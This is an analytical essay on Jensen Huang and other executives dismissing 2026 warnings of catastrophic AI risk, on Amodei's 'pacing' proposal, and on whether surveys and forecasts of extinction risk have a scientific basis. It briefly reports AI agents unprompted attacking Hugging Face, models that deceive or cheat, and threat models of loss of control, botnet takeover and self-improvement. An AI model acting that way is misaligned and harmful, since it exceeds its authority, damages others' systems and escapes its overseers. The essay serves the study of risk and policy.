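# Executives who dismiss AI safety warnings as speculative: the case for and against early precaution

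## The warnings of 2026 and what executives said against them

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Researchers have debated it for decades. The debate reached the general public in September 2026, because employees and chief executives of the companies that build the most capable systems ("frontier AI") said openly that the danger was large enough to justify slowing down. Other executives called these warnings unscientific, self-serving and harmful. The best known is Jensen Huang, co-founder and chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips that much of the AI industry uses.

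A warning here means a public claim that catastrophic risk is large enough to justify action now. A dismissal is a public claim that such a warning deserves no weight in policy, whatever reason the speaker gives. Much criticism doesn't meet that definition. For example, an executive may find a particular probability too high and still want outsiders to test new models.

### Possible, likely, near

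Most of the people giving the warnings fear roughly the same chain of events. AI companies already use their systems to help build the next ones, and the more of that work the systems take over, the faster each generation arrives. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. It could eventually lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans in nearly every domain. Nobody has yet solved the alignment problem, which is how to reliably make such a system pursue the goals its developers intended. If a company built one anyway, and it could break into computers and gather money and machines, people might be unable to stop it. Some warnings also cover people using AI to mount cyberattacks or make biological weapons, which could happen without AI escaping human control.

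"AI could kill everyone" can express three different claims. The weakest is that catastrophe is possible, meaning that at least one path leads to it and nobody can rule it out. A stronger claim is that catastrophe is likely, which need not mean more probable than not, since a one-in-ten chance of everyone dying is large by any ordinary standard of safety. The third claim is that catastrophe is only years away, so any response must come soon.

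A person can accept any of these claims without accepting the next. Someone might think the catastrophe is possible but so improbable that the money should go to other dangers. Someone else might think it is quite likely in the long run but a century away, so research makes sense now and rules can wait. Evidence can also support one claim without supporting another. If an AI agent escapes from a test environment, loss of control becomes easier to believe in, but the escape is almost no help in predicting when a catastrophe would happen.

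Much of the dispute of September 2026 consists of people answering claims their opponents did not make. Huang said there was a 0% chance that 2030 would be the end of the world. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, had put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10% "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. If ten percentage points are spread evenly over those ten years, purely for the arithmetic, a little over four fall before the end of 2030. The two men therefore disagree about 2030 by less than the headlines suggest, and anyone who expects the danger to grow as the systems become more powerful would put most of the ten points later. According to Whiteside, in *How Jensen Huang sees AI safety, innovation*, Huang also called it "completely false" that humanity would be gone in a decade. Hubinger had not said it would be, since a risk of just over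 10% leaves an almost 90% chance that humanity survives.

A risk estimate also needs to specify the event it refers to. Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20% has been reported as the chance of two different events. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) describes it as the chance that AI causes societal collapse, while Common Dreams describes it as the chance that AI wipes out humanity. The difference matters because societies have collapsed before and left most of their members alive.

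### September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. Coxon was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". He added that this was "not a marketing stunt" and that executives who sounded measured in the press expressed fear in private. Fortune (2026) reported that the post had more than 150 million views within two days. In a separate article published the same day, Fortune (2026) counted at least four occasions since 2023 on which more senior people had said much the same thing.

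Coxon's charge was narrower than the version that spread. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure they operate under, but did not call it fake. He also told a reporter, for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), that he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested.

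Coxon's best-known sentence reports other people's belief that catastrophe could come soon, without giving a probability. Colleagues responded the same night. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and gave his own figure of more than 10%, adding that Anthropic was trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, perhaps within a few years. He said that concern rises with seniority. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) includes all three statements, along with the standard objection that Anthropic and OpenAI hype their products to raise their valuations and to invite rules that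 suit incumbents.

Coxon himself later went further. CBN's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'* quotes him as seeing "a strong chance that we could all die in the immediate future" if development does not slow down from its current rate.

Four days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that responded to the alarm with a proposal. He gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that since about the summer, he writes, AI had been advancing drastically faster, mainly because AI was helping to build AI, and this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. The second is an incident in July in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned and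 more capable swarm might take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This would be a much smaller event than extinction, but the forecast is much easier to check than most in this debate because it includes a mechanism and a timeframe.

What he proposes is "pacing", a deliberate slowing of capability gains so that safety work can keep up. He says explicitly that it does not mean halting training. It has three steps:

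- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can verify safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally awkward for competitors to do and would need government support.
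- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei also explains why he did not back a slowdown when others called for one in 2023. He says nobody could have used the extra time then, because the models were too weak to deceive, cheat or attack anything in an interesting way. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in instructive ways, he argues, so an extra year or two would now produce real knowledge. Although the argument is convenient for Amodei, whose company spent the intervening years building models, it isn't a bad one.

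Endorsements followed within days. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would adopt the embedded evaluators. Earlier in the week he had told employees that OpenAI was considering slowing its most advanced work, according to people who spoke anonymously to Business Standard. Elon Musk, whose companies include the AI developer xAI, posted "Dario is right". Financial Express also lists support from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said the essay "points towards the right path forward", and from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Anthropic. But Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would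 do little about Amodei's first worry, since a model kept in-house can still help to build the next one.

The people warning about AI differed in how alarmed they were. In January 2026 Amodei himself criticised "doomerism" in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He complained that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices rose to the top, using language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and demanding extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. Huang could have agreed with most of that. In November Amodei rejected the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argued that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do, and that good choices can make it very small. He called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, and proposed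 legislation on risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing. Hubinger's number is compatible with Amodei's view that the risk isn't fixed, so long as one reads the number as a guess about what people will actually do.

### Dismissals before 2026

Prominent people in AI had been rejecting such fears for at least a decade before Huang did. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said in 2015 that he did not work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. With this comparison, Ng granted that the problem might be real one day but denied that it was near.

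In 2017 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), objected instead to the effect of the warnings. During a live broadcast from his home, he said that he did not understand people who drum up doomsday scenarios, and he called their talk irresponsible. He argued that if AI were slowed down, people would die whom safer cars and better diagnosis could have saved.

In 2023, after ChatGPT had brought the question to a mass audience, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the BBC that the idea of AI taking over the world was ridiculous. He held that people were projecting human nature onto machines, which have no drive to dominate unless somebody builds one in. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a similar argument that June in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, calling it a category error to suppose that AI will decide to kill humanity, because AI is not a living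 thing with evolved motives. Both men were disputing the possibility of catastrophe, or at least of one caused by an AI's own motives. Andreessen also divided the people calling for restrictions into sincere believers and opportunists who stood to profit from the rules. Huang has since repeated nearly all of these arguments, usually without the theory behind them.

### What Huang said, January to September 2026

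Huang's first widely reported statement of the year came in January on No Priors, a technology podcast. Without naming anyone, he said "very well respected people" had done a lot of damage with a "doomer narrative, end of the world narrative, science fiction narrative" that did not help the public, the industry or governments. He also rejected the idea of a "god AI", a single system with supreme command of human language, genomes, proteins and physics. He said he saw no researchers with "any reasonable ability" to create one. He allowed that it might arrive someday, but suggested the timescale was biblical or galactic. Tom's Hardware reported the remarks in *Jensen Huang claims that 'god AI' is a myth*.

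Huang's "God complex" remark, made in April, was about jobs, though people have often misread it and some headline writers later tied it to an AI apocalypse. The National's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang blames CEOs with 'God complex' for AI stigma* makes the context clear. Huang was a guest on Memos to the President, a podcast of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank. When its president, Ylli Bajraktari, asked him about polling and a growing stigma around AI, Huang attacked forecasts of mass unemployment. He paraphrased Amodei's projection that AI would wipe out half of the jobs for new graduates, called such comments unhelpful, and said they came from people "who are like me, CEOs". Somehow, he said, "they adopt a God complex" when they become chief executives. He countered that AI had created more than half a million jobs in a couple of years. Some weeks before that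 interview, Huang had argued with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel over export controls on Nvidia's chips. When Patel cited Amodei's comparison of AI to enriched uranium, Huang called it "lunacy" and "a lousy and illogical analogy".

In July he addressed extinction directly. At the opening of a Fort Worth factory that makes AI systems for Nvidia, he told Axios that the idea of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense", and he said the same of the prediction that AI would destroy half of American jobs. He wanted Washington to stop letting "science fiction" shape policy and to consult more than "one or two" chief executives. He also suggested that some companies hoped for government help in "creating regulations to their advantage". Again he named no company, though Anthropic and OpenAI, both Nvidia customers, were the ones pressing Washington to take the risks seriously.

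In early September, a few days before Coxon resigned, Huang told officials from the G20 countries at a meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, "Don't regulate hypothetical, theoretical harm. Regulate actual and pragmatic harm." He added that technical advances in model training were doing more for safety than the rules that the Biden administration and others had proposed, according to Mint's *Tech CEOs, Trump administration ask G-20 to adopt pro-AI policies*. He also told the officials that being "left behind" was "the single worst outcome" for a country, according to The Standard's *Nvidia CEO urges G20 to avoid AI rules on 'theoretical' harms*.

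After Coxon's post and Amodei's essay appeared, Huang spoke about them four times in ten days. On 14 September he was on stage at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles when President Trump telephoned and called the dangers a "hoax". Huang agreed that Trump had seen through the issue. The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* reports that at the same event he also called Coxon courageous for speaking up and said organisations should take whistleblowers seriously, which suggests he had some respect for the other side. He objected that the panic had created a "false choice" between speed and safety. The next day, in San Francisco, he said "we don't need new laws – we don't need new regulations", arguing that market forces already reward companies that wait until a product is ready.

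Huang made his harshest remarks in a CBS interview that aired around 20 September, in which he gave a 0% chance that the world would end in 2030. He said it made no sense to him that the people building the technology were stirring up fear about it, "so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons". He then said he did not know their motives, but he suggested one. He claimed that companies asking for a slowdown were "not asking for more laws" and that "They're asking to be relieved of the laws we do have." *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports these remarks and notes that Huang called concern about AI safety legitimate in the same conversation.

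On 23 September the *New York Times* podcaster Ezra Klein released an interview in which he put Hinton's estimate to Huang. "That 10 percent chance is not grounded on science", Huang said. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." He said such predictions were hurtful and might scare young people out of going to college, and he said of the people who make them, "Their track record is literally horrible." Scribner adds that Hinton had told CNN in August that estimates like his own amount to a "wild guess", so the two disagree less than they seem to about where the number comes from.

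### Six claims

Taken together, these statements contain six separate claims, and each could be true or false whatever the fate of the others.

1. **The estimates are unscientific.** A figure such as 10% rests on no research, whoever utters it.
2. **The forecasters' record is bad.** People who predicted harm from AI have been wrong before, so nobody should rely on them now. To test this one has to say which predictions count. Forecasts of job losses, of misuse and of extinction have different authors and different dates, and the forecasts of extinction by 2030 or 2036 have not yet fallen due.
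3. **Their motives are suspect.** Huang has named several motives. In July the companies wanted new rules that would favour them, and in September they wanted relief from old laws. He has also suggested that some of the talk drums up business for the cybersecurity industry. A company could want all of this at once, but each motive predicts different lobbying.
4. **Governments should regulate only actual harm.** Existing law covers the harms that have happened, and new rules should wait until somebody shows a gap in it.
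5. **The forecasters are arrogant.** Success in running a company has persuaded them that they can see the future of society.
6. **The warnings do damage.** They frighten students and workers, discourage firms from adopting AI, and leave whole countries behind.

The six claims would establish different things if they were true. Weak methods and a poor record would be reasons to trust the estimates less. Bad motives and arrogance concern the people rather than the estimates, and matter mainly where listeners can't check what they are told. The claim about regulation is the strongest of the six, because someone could accept Hubinger's figure and still hold that rules written in advance would address the wrong problem. The claim about damage depends on the others, because a warning is partly meant to frighten people, and that is a serious fault only if the danger is imaginary.

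Huang also moves between jobs and extinction without saying so, though a critic could be right about one and wrong about the other. The charge of arrogance began as a reply to a forecast about employment. The harm he describes to Klein is young people skipping college, which would come from fear of unemployment rather than fear of death.

### What Huang concedes

Nearly every one of these interviews also contains a qualification, and the headlines mostly left it out. "Safety is paramount", Huang said in San Francisco, and "in a lot of ways, it's job one". He called it an engineering problem. If a company is out of control and its product is not going to be safe, he continued, it should "take a pause and make sure you get it right", words that The Irish Times prints alongside his rejection of new laws. To CBS he said that compromising safety "can't happen" and that the industry should go "as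 fast as we can, but not faster than we should". He compared AI with aviation, according to Whiteside, where a constant concern with safety is necessary and gives passengers no cause for worry. (Huang resigned as chief executive for a short time that autumn and has since returned to the post.)

Nvidia also acted on this. On 28 September it released its Open Agent Safety Platform, software and hardware controls that confine AI agents to isolated environments and shut them down if they try to leave. One of its vice presidents said the platform could have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, and Huang said in a statement for the launch that AI's potential "will only be realized if we solve AI safety" (Hong, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*). Huang evidently accepts that AI agents can exceed their authority, so he does not dismiss the whole subject as science fiction.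 He rejects the further claims that this leads to catastrophe and that new laws are needed.

Huang and Amodei are closer than "0%" and "kill us all" would suggest. Both say that a company should stop when its product is unsafe. Huang would leave that decision to each company's own judgement about its own product, with customers and courts to punish mistakes. Amodei does not trust that arrangement, because a company that pauses alone loses ground to a rival that doesn't. He therefore wants outsiders inside the companies, common limits, and eventually legislation. Huang's statements still count as dismissals because he wants policy to give the warnings no weight, but he can make them without believing that AI is harmless.

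### The other executives

Few others went as far as Huang. Brad Gerstner, chief executive of the investment firm Altimeter Capital, came closest. In the week of the essay, he objected to "hyperbolic scare tactics" that he thought were "hiding behind a political agenda". He too questioned the motives behind the warnings, but he suggested they were political rather than financial.

Andrew Feldman runs Cerebras, an AI chipmaker that competes with Nvidia and counts OpenAI among its customers. At the TechCrunch Disrupt conference in October, he criticised the negative public story about AI and suggested that some industry leaders should watch how they talk about its future. He said people should hear more about cancer becoming treatable, but also that every powerful technology brings the problem of bad people getting hold of it, and that "we have to regulate it reasonably". Mullick (2026), in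 *Cerebras CEO pushes back on AI doomsday fears*, fairly describes this as pushback, though it hardly amounts to a dismissal as defined above. Feldman has the same commercial reason as Huang to want more computing, yet he still favours some regulation.

Amazon declined to back an industry-wide slowdown. A spokesperson said that the company did not see "a choice between progress and safety" and that models should come out only when ready, after rigorous testing. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, defended those who issued the warnings. He told CNBC that he did not find them alarmist or self-interested, and that "regulation is not a nasty, dangerous word". On 15 September, nine years after his remarks about doomsday scenarios, Zuckerberg said that AI companies should rely on independent evaluators and advisers to make sure that their models are safe. This proposal overlaps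 with the first of Amodei's three steps.

Altman's and Musk's positions are the hardest to classify. In early September, at the same G20 meeting as Huang, they and Zuckerberg cautioned governments that aggressive regulation could limit the benefits of AI. About ten days later, both Altman and Musk endorsed pacing. They may want companies to coordinate without government interference, but Amodei had written that some of that coordination would need government support. Or they may have changed their minds, since Coxon's post and the uproar over it came between the two statements. Altman's position became even less clear on 15 September, when he told a conference in San Francisco that he was "very confident" in the industry's ability to develop AI safely and "disappointed by how it's been framed".

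Meta's leaders had spent years arguing against such warnings, but in November its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that how humanity acts over the next year will greatly affect the world it gets. He described models that automate AI research and improve themselves past human ability, and he warned that people could lose control of them. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", he wrote. He believed a good outcome was possible, but said it probably required the whole industry to depart from its "default path". As Common Dreams reports the post, Wang did not put a number on the risk. Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, agreed with Wang's main point but noted that he had not said that Meta would slow down or stop, or that governments should make it do so.

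## Whether the risk estimates have a scientific basis

Huang objected that no science or research supports the 10% figure. Weather forecasters have records of thousands of similar days, so anyone can check how often it rained after they gave a 30% chance, but there are no known past cases of a civilisation building superintelligence to check the 10% figure against. If "scientific" means measured, Huang is right. That leaves open whether the figure is informative and whether a different one, such as zero, has a better basis.

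### Three ways to support a probability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the most careful case that the risk estimates lack a scientific basis in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic with past frequencies, a theory, or expert judgement, and that all three fail for human extinction caused by AI.

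Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident from how often similar drivers have had accidents. Statisticians call such a group a reference class. Human extinction by AI has no reference class. People have proposed substitutes, such as extinctions of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people at once. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that nobody can learn from these whether developers will build superintelligence or lose control of it. The number of deaths AI has caused so far is no better a guide than these analogies. The pseudonymous blogger titotal writes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trendline drawn through those deaths would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that this estimate would apply only to today's technology.

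A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has wiped out a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the rare large ones. Physicists can also work out, partly from nuclear weapons tests, how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin farming worldwide. There are no comparable records or theory for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a brain. Even if they are right, their estimates don't help predict whether people would keep control of such an AI.

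That leaves expert judgement, or subjective probability, which is a measure of how strongly someone believes something. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such numbers in principle, even for unique events. Good geopolitical forecasters produce them routinely, and their scores over hundreds of questions show that they deserve some trust. But calling many elections correctly gives a person no authority on alien landings, and Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction by AI is about as far as alien landings are from the questions on which forecasters have proved themselves.

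They also argue mathematically that a forecaster's overall score can hide large errors about rare events. In their example, two forecasters know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it, but the second never reports less than 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. Her estimate for that event, the kind at issue here, is ten thousand times too high, yet her overall score hardly suffers. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only one question in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, and the penalty on each is tiny. By their calculation, the first forecaster needs on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of coming out ahead under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, she needs about a trillion.

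These enormous numbers assume that the two forecasters answer different sets of questions, so luck on the ordinary questions outweighs the difference between them. If they answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out. A rough calculation under otherwise identical assumptions then shows that detecting the bias would take about a hundred thousand questions with either score, or about a thousand if every question concerns an event with a true chance below 1%. The bias is therefore detectable in principle, contrary to the original claim. In practice this does little to support forecasts of extinction, because nobody has a thousand resolved questions that resemble it.

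### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high. They argue that people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to go into AI research, and that a high estimate has become a way to show commitment among people who work on AI safety. Both points are plausible. They also note that the logarithmic score imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who says 0% and turns out to be wrong, so an unsure forecaster has reason to report the upper end of her range. This argument is weaker. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%. She should report the average, about 10%, which is also the probability she should use if she were betting. Her estimate is half the higher figure and about 100 times the lower one, but she hasn't exaggerated the risk.

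The essay sets aside the reasons forecasters might guess too low. It argues that people who want to restrict others' freedom bear the burden of proof, so only upward errors need scrutiny for now. That principle about who must justify what provides no evidence that the risk is small. A reader raised a related objection beneath the essay: if nobody can estimate the risk, what justifies the essay's confident claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably make things worse? An argument for that claim was promised for a later essay, and it is needed because the claim does not follow from anything in this one.

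Defenders of forecasting argue more generally that governments cannot avoid judging how likely things are. A minister who ignores a 10% estimate is acting as if the true number were low. If she states her own number, others can challenge it, compare it with rival estimates and hold her to it later. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such numbers carry unearned authority and that people interpret the same number in very different ways. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Such estimates probably mislead people who read them in headlines, though they probably help forecasters argue with each other.

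Huang could use most of this argument, but it does not support his conclusion. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restrictions on AI development but favour government policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would be worth having even if the risk were negligible. In their view, governments should ignore the 10% estimate but still take the danger into account.

### What AI researchers say when asked

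If the estimates are judgements, it matters who made them. The largest regular attempt to find out is a survey by the research group AI Impacts, whose leader writes in the group's *FAQ* that she conducted it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2024 survey went out in December, but the results did not appear until September 2026, the month Coxon resigned.

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, describes a survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. He reports that over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The Czech technology site Smartmania, in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18%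 from 1,489 answers to that question. The political writer Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reports a lower quartile of 1% and an upper quartile of 25%, with some answers as high as 100%.

Hanania is right that the field disagrees about the size of the risk. A quarter of the respondents gave estimates at least twenty-five times as high as any from another quarter. But he concludes that the field can't agree on anything, and the respondents agreed much more about what to do. Alexander reports that 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority, which must include many people whose risk estimates were well below the median.

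The headlines omit that the survey question has no deadline and combines extinction with permanent disempowerment. A researcher who expects machines to run the world in 2300, with humans alive and comfortable but powerless, could therefore give a high number. Hubinger's estimate is of the chance that everyone will be dead within ten years, so the survey result neither confirms nor contradicts it.

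The wording of survey questions also affects the estimates. In 2023, AI Impacts put several versions of the extinction question to its 2,778 respondents. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, in the peer-reviewed report of that round, found that between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the version. That thirteen-point difference is fairly modest compared with the effect of wording on predicted dates. When the survey asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, the median answer was 2047, but a similar question about automating every occupation produced 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the methods, treats such framing effects as a well-documented weakness of expert surveys.

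The response rate is a bigger problem. About a tenth of the people invited to the latest round answered, so only about one in twenty of those invited are known to have put the risk at 10% or more. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among about 20,000 researchers invited to the 2023 round. He declined after reading the questions because he thought many of them took the existential-risk view for granted, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many sceptics did the same, the published median is too high. Grace and colleagues checked for participation bias, and AI Impacts maintains that critics underrate the method, partly because its write-up of the 2022 round was too terse. But these checks can compare respondents with non-respondents only on what is known about both groups, and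 that doesn't include non-respondents' views on extinction.

Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the organisers asked the audience an adapted version of the same question. The median answer fell in the 40–60% range, against 5% among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The AI Impacts respondents are surely less self-selected than people who chose to attend an event on AI risk, but the comparison gives some idea of how much self-selection can affect the estimates.

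*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports estimates from 241 language models from 33 developers. Allowing the models more reasoning barely changed their estimates but widened their stated uncertainty, mostly upwards. Language models learn from human writing, where 10% is a familiar answer, so their agreement adds little independent support for that figure.

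### Why the experts disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field tried to find out why risk estimates vary. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people and surveyed the 111 AI experts who responded, about a tenth of the total. Most were academics, and fewer than a dozen worked on AI safety. They rated their agreement with nine statements and their knowledge of various technical terms.

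The answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a system that misbehaves, and that the catastrophic risks are overstated. Others saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive for self-preservation without anyone building it in. LeCun and Andreessen disagreed with the people giving the warnings about whether AI is a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent, and Field's data suggest that ordinary researchers are divided on this too.

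Field thinks that much of the scepticism may come from not knowing the literature. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" at least fairly well, 15% agreed that misbehaving AI can always be switched off, compared with 41% of the rest. Only 21% knew "instrumental convergence" that well. The term refers to the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had even heard of it.)

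The evidence for this diagnosis is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that the risks are overstated was only 0.23, so each accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The influence could also run the other way, because people who already worry about a danger read about it. People who know the terms of astrology are presumably also more inclined to believe in it. In Field's own experiment, respondents read a short passage, in most cases a warning about advanced technology, and their opinions hardly changed. One would expect even a short passage to have some effect if ignorance were the main obstacle.

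His most useful finding may be that some respondents were both worried and sceptical. Of those who responded, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that those risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

### Forecasting tournaments

Unlike surveys, which collect first reactions, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 gave participants months to argue and paid them for persuading each other. Few changed their minds. The participants included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting political and economic events. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the median AI expert finished with a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster's estimate was 0.38%,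 and three-quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less.

Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters over the subject experts if they had to trust anyone, because trained forecasters have tended to beat subject experts in other areas. But superforecasters earned their title on questions with many precedents, and this question has none. Months of paid argument failed to bring the two groups to agreement, which suggests that their disagreement comes from assumptions that no evidence available in 2022 could settle.

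The organisers have since set up a standing panel, and in May and June 2026 they asked it about catastrophe again. The question in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) was how likely AI is to cause a disaster in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. Such a disaster is much less severe than extinction, so the answers are not comparable with those of 2022. The panel answered separately for two scenarios. If AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, the median expert puts the chance of such a disaster at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert puts it at 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100.

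Much of the dispute over the 10% is therefore about how fast AI will improve. Forecasters can build a track record on that question because results come in every few months, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend forecasts of this kind. The panel also disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a large one came. The median expert gave a 62% chance of a smaller disaster by 2050, meaning a single event driven by AI that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster, who was less alarmed than the experts in 2022, gave 70%.

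### What Hinton's figure refers to

Hinton's 10 to 20% has circulated both as a chance of societal collapse and as a chance of extinction. In September he addressed extinction specifically, telling the BBC's *Newsnight* that 10% was "not an unreasonable estimate" of the risk that AI wipes out humanity in the next ten years. He confirmed the figure when asked, according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), but added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it." He had made a similar point in August, when he explained his "wild guess" remark on CNN by saying that there is too little evidence to calculate precise probabilities, Scribner reports.

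Hinton means extinction, at least at the lower end of his range, and he intends the number as a rough estimate. Others tend to drop that qualification when they repeat it. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* quotes him as saying simply that there is a 10% chance. Hubinger's estimate also changed when it was repeated. He wrote "within the next decade", but the summary at the top of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) shortens this to "this decade", which brings the deadline forward by about six years.

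Other estimates of 10% concern much smaller events. NDTV also cites a panel of more than 270 experts, convened by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, who estimated a 10% chance that, without further safeguards, AI would kill over a million people or cause more than $100 billion in losses within five years. One severe hurricane can cause losses that large. Only 9 of the panellists worked for a frontier AI company, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so few had one to promote.

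Some people who have worked at AI companies give much higher estimates than Hinton. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk of extinction at about 50% and gives no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming governments don't regulate and companies don't agree to slow down. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) compares these figures with Hubinger's and notes that they rest on different assumptions. Smartmania reports that Irving's estimate comes from a series of interviews whose makers admit that they found participants through their own contacts and that most of those who agreed had something they wanted to say.

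Williams's condition matters more than it may seem to. Astronomers can calculate the danger from an asteroid before considering a remedy, because its path does not depend on what anyone says about it. The danger from AI, however, depends at every stage on what developers and governments do. Someone who expects them to respond well will give a low estimate of the risk, but a government that relaxed because of that estimate would undermine the assumption behind it. None of the surveys described here can show how many of the low estimates rest on that assumption.

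### The same test for 0%

Huang's estimate of a 0% chance of the world ending in 2030 is also a judgement, since no past frequency supports it and no theory implies it. Taken literally, it could not be revised even while the catastrophe was happening. Bayes' theorem, the usual rule for revising beliefs, multiplies the starting probability by a factor that reflects the new evidence, so a starting probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.

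Huang presumably meant "too small to bother with", and expert estimates for 2030 are also low. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert puts the chance by 2030 of a disaster well short of extinction at between 0.08% and 1%, depending on how fast AI improves. That is closer to Huang's view than to an estimate of 10%. But the same experts put the chance at 10% by 2100 if progress is rapid, so a low estimate for 2030 is a poor reason to ignore the subject.

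Reaching 2030 without a catastrophe would do little to show which risk estimates are right. Suppose one forecaster says there is a 0% chance of catastrophe by then and another says 10%. If nothing happens, the first gave that outcome a 100% chance and the second gave it 90%, so the result favours the first by about 1.1 to 1. Someone who had considered the two equally likely to be right should now be about 53% confident in the first. It would take 22 independent tests of this kind, all with the same result, to favour the 0% forecaster by ten to one.

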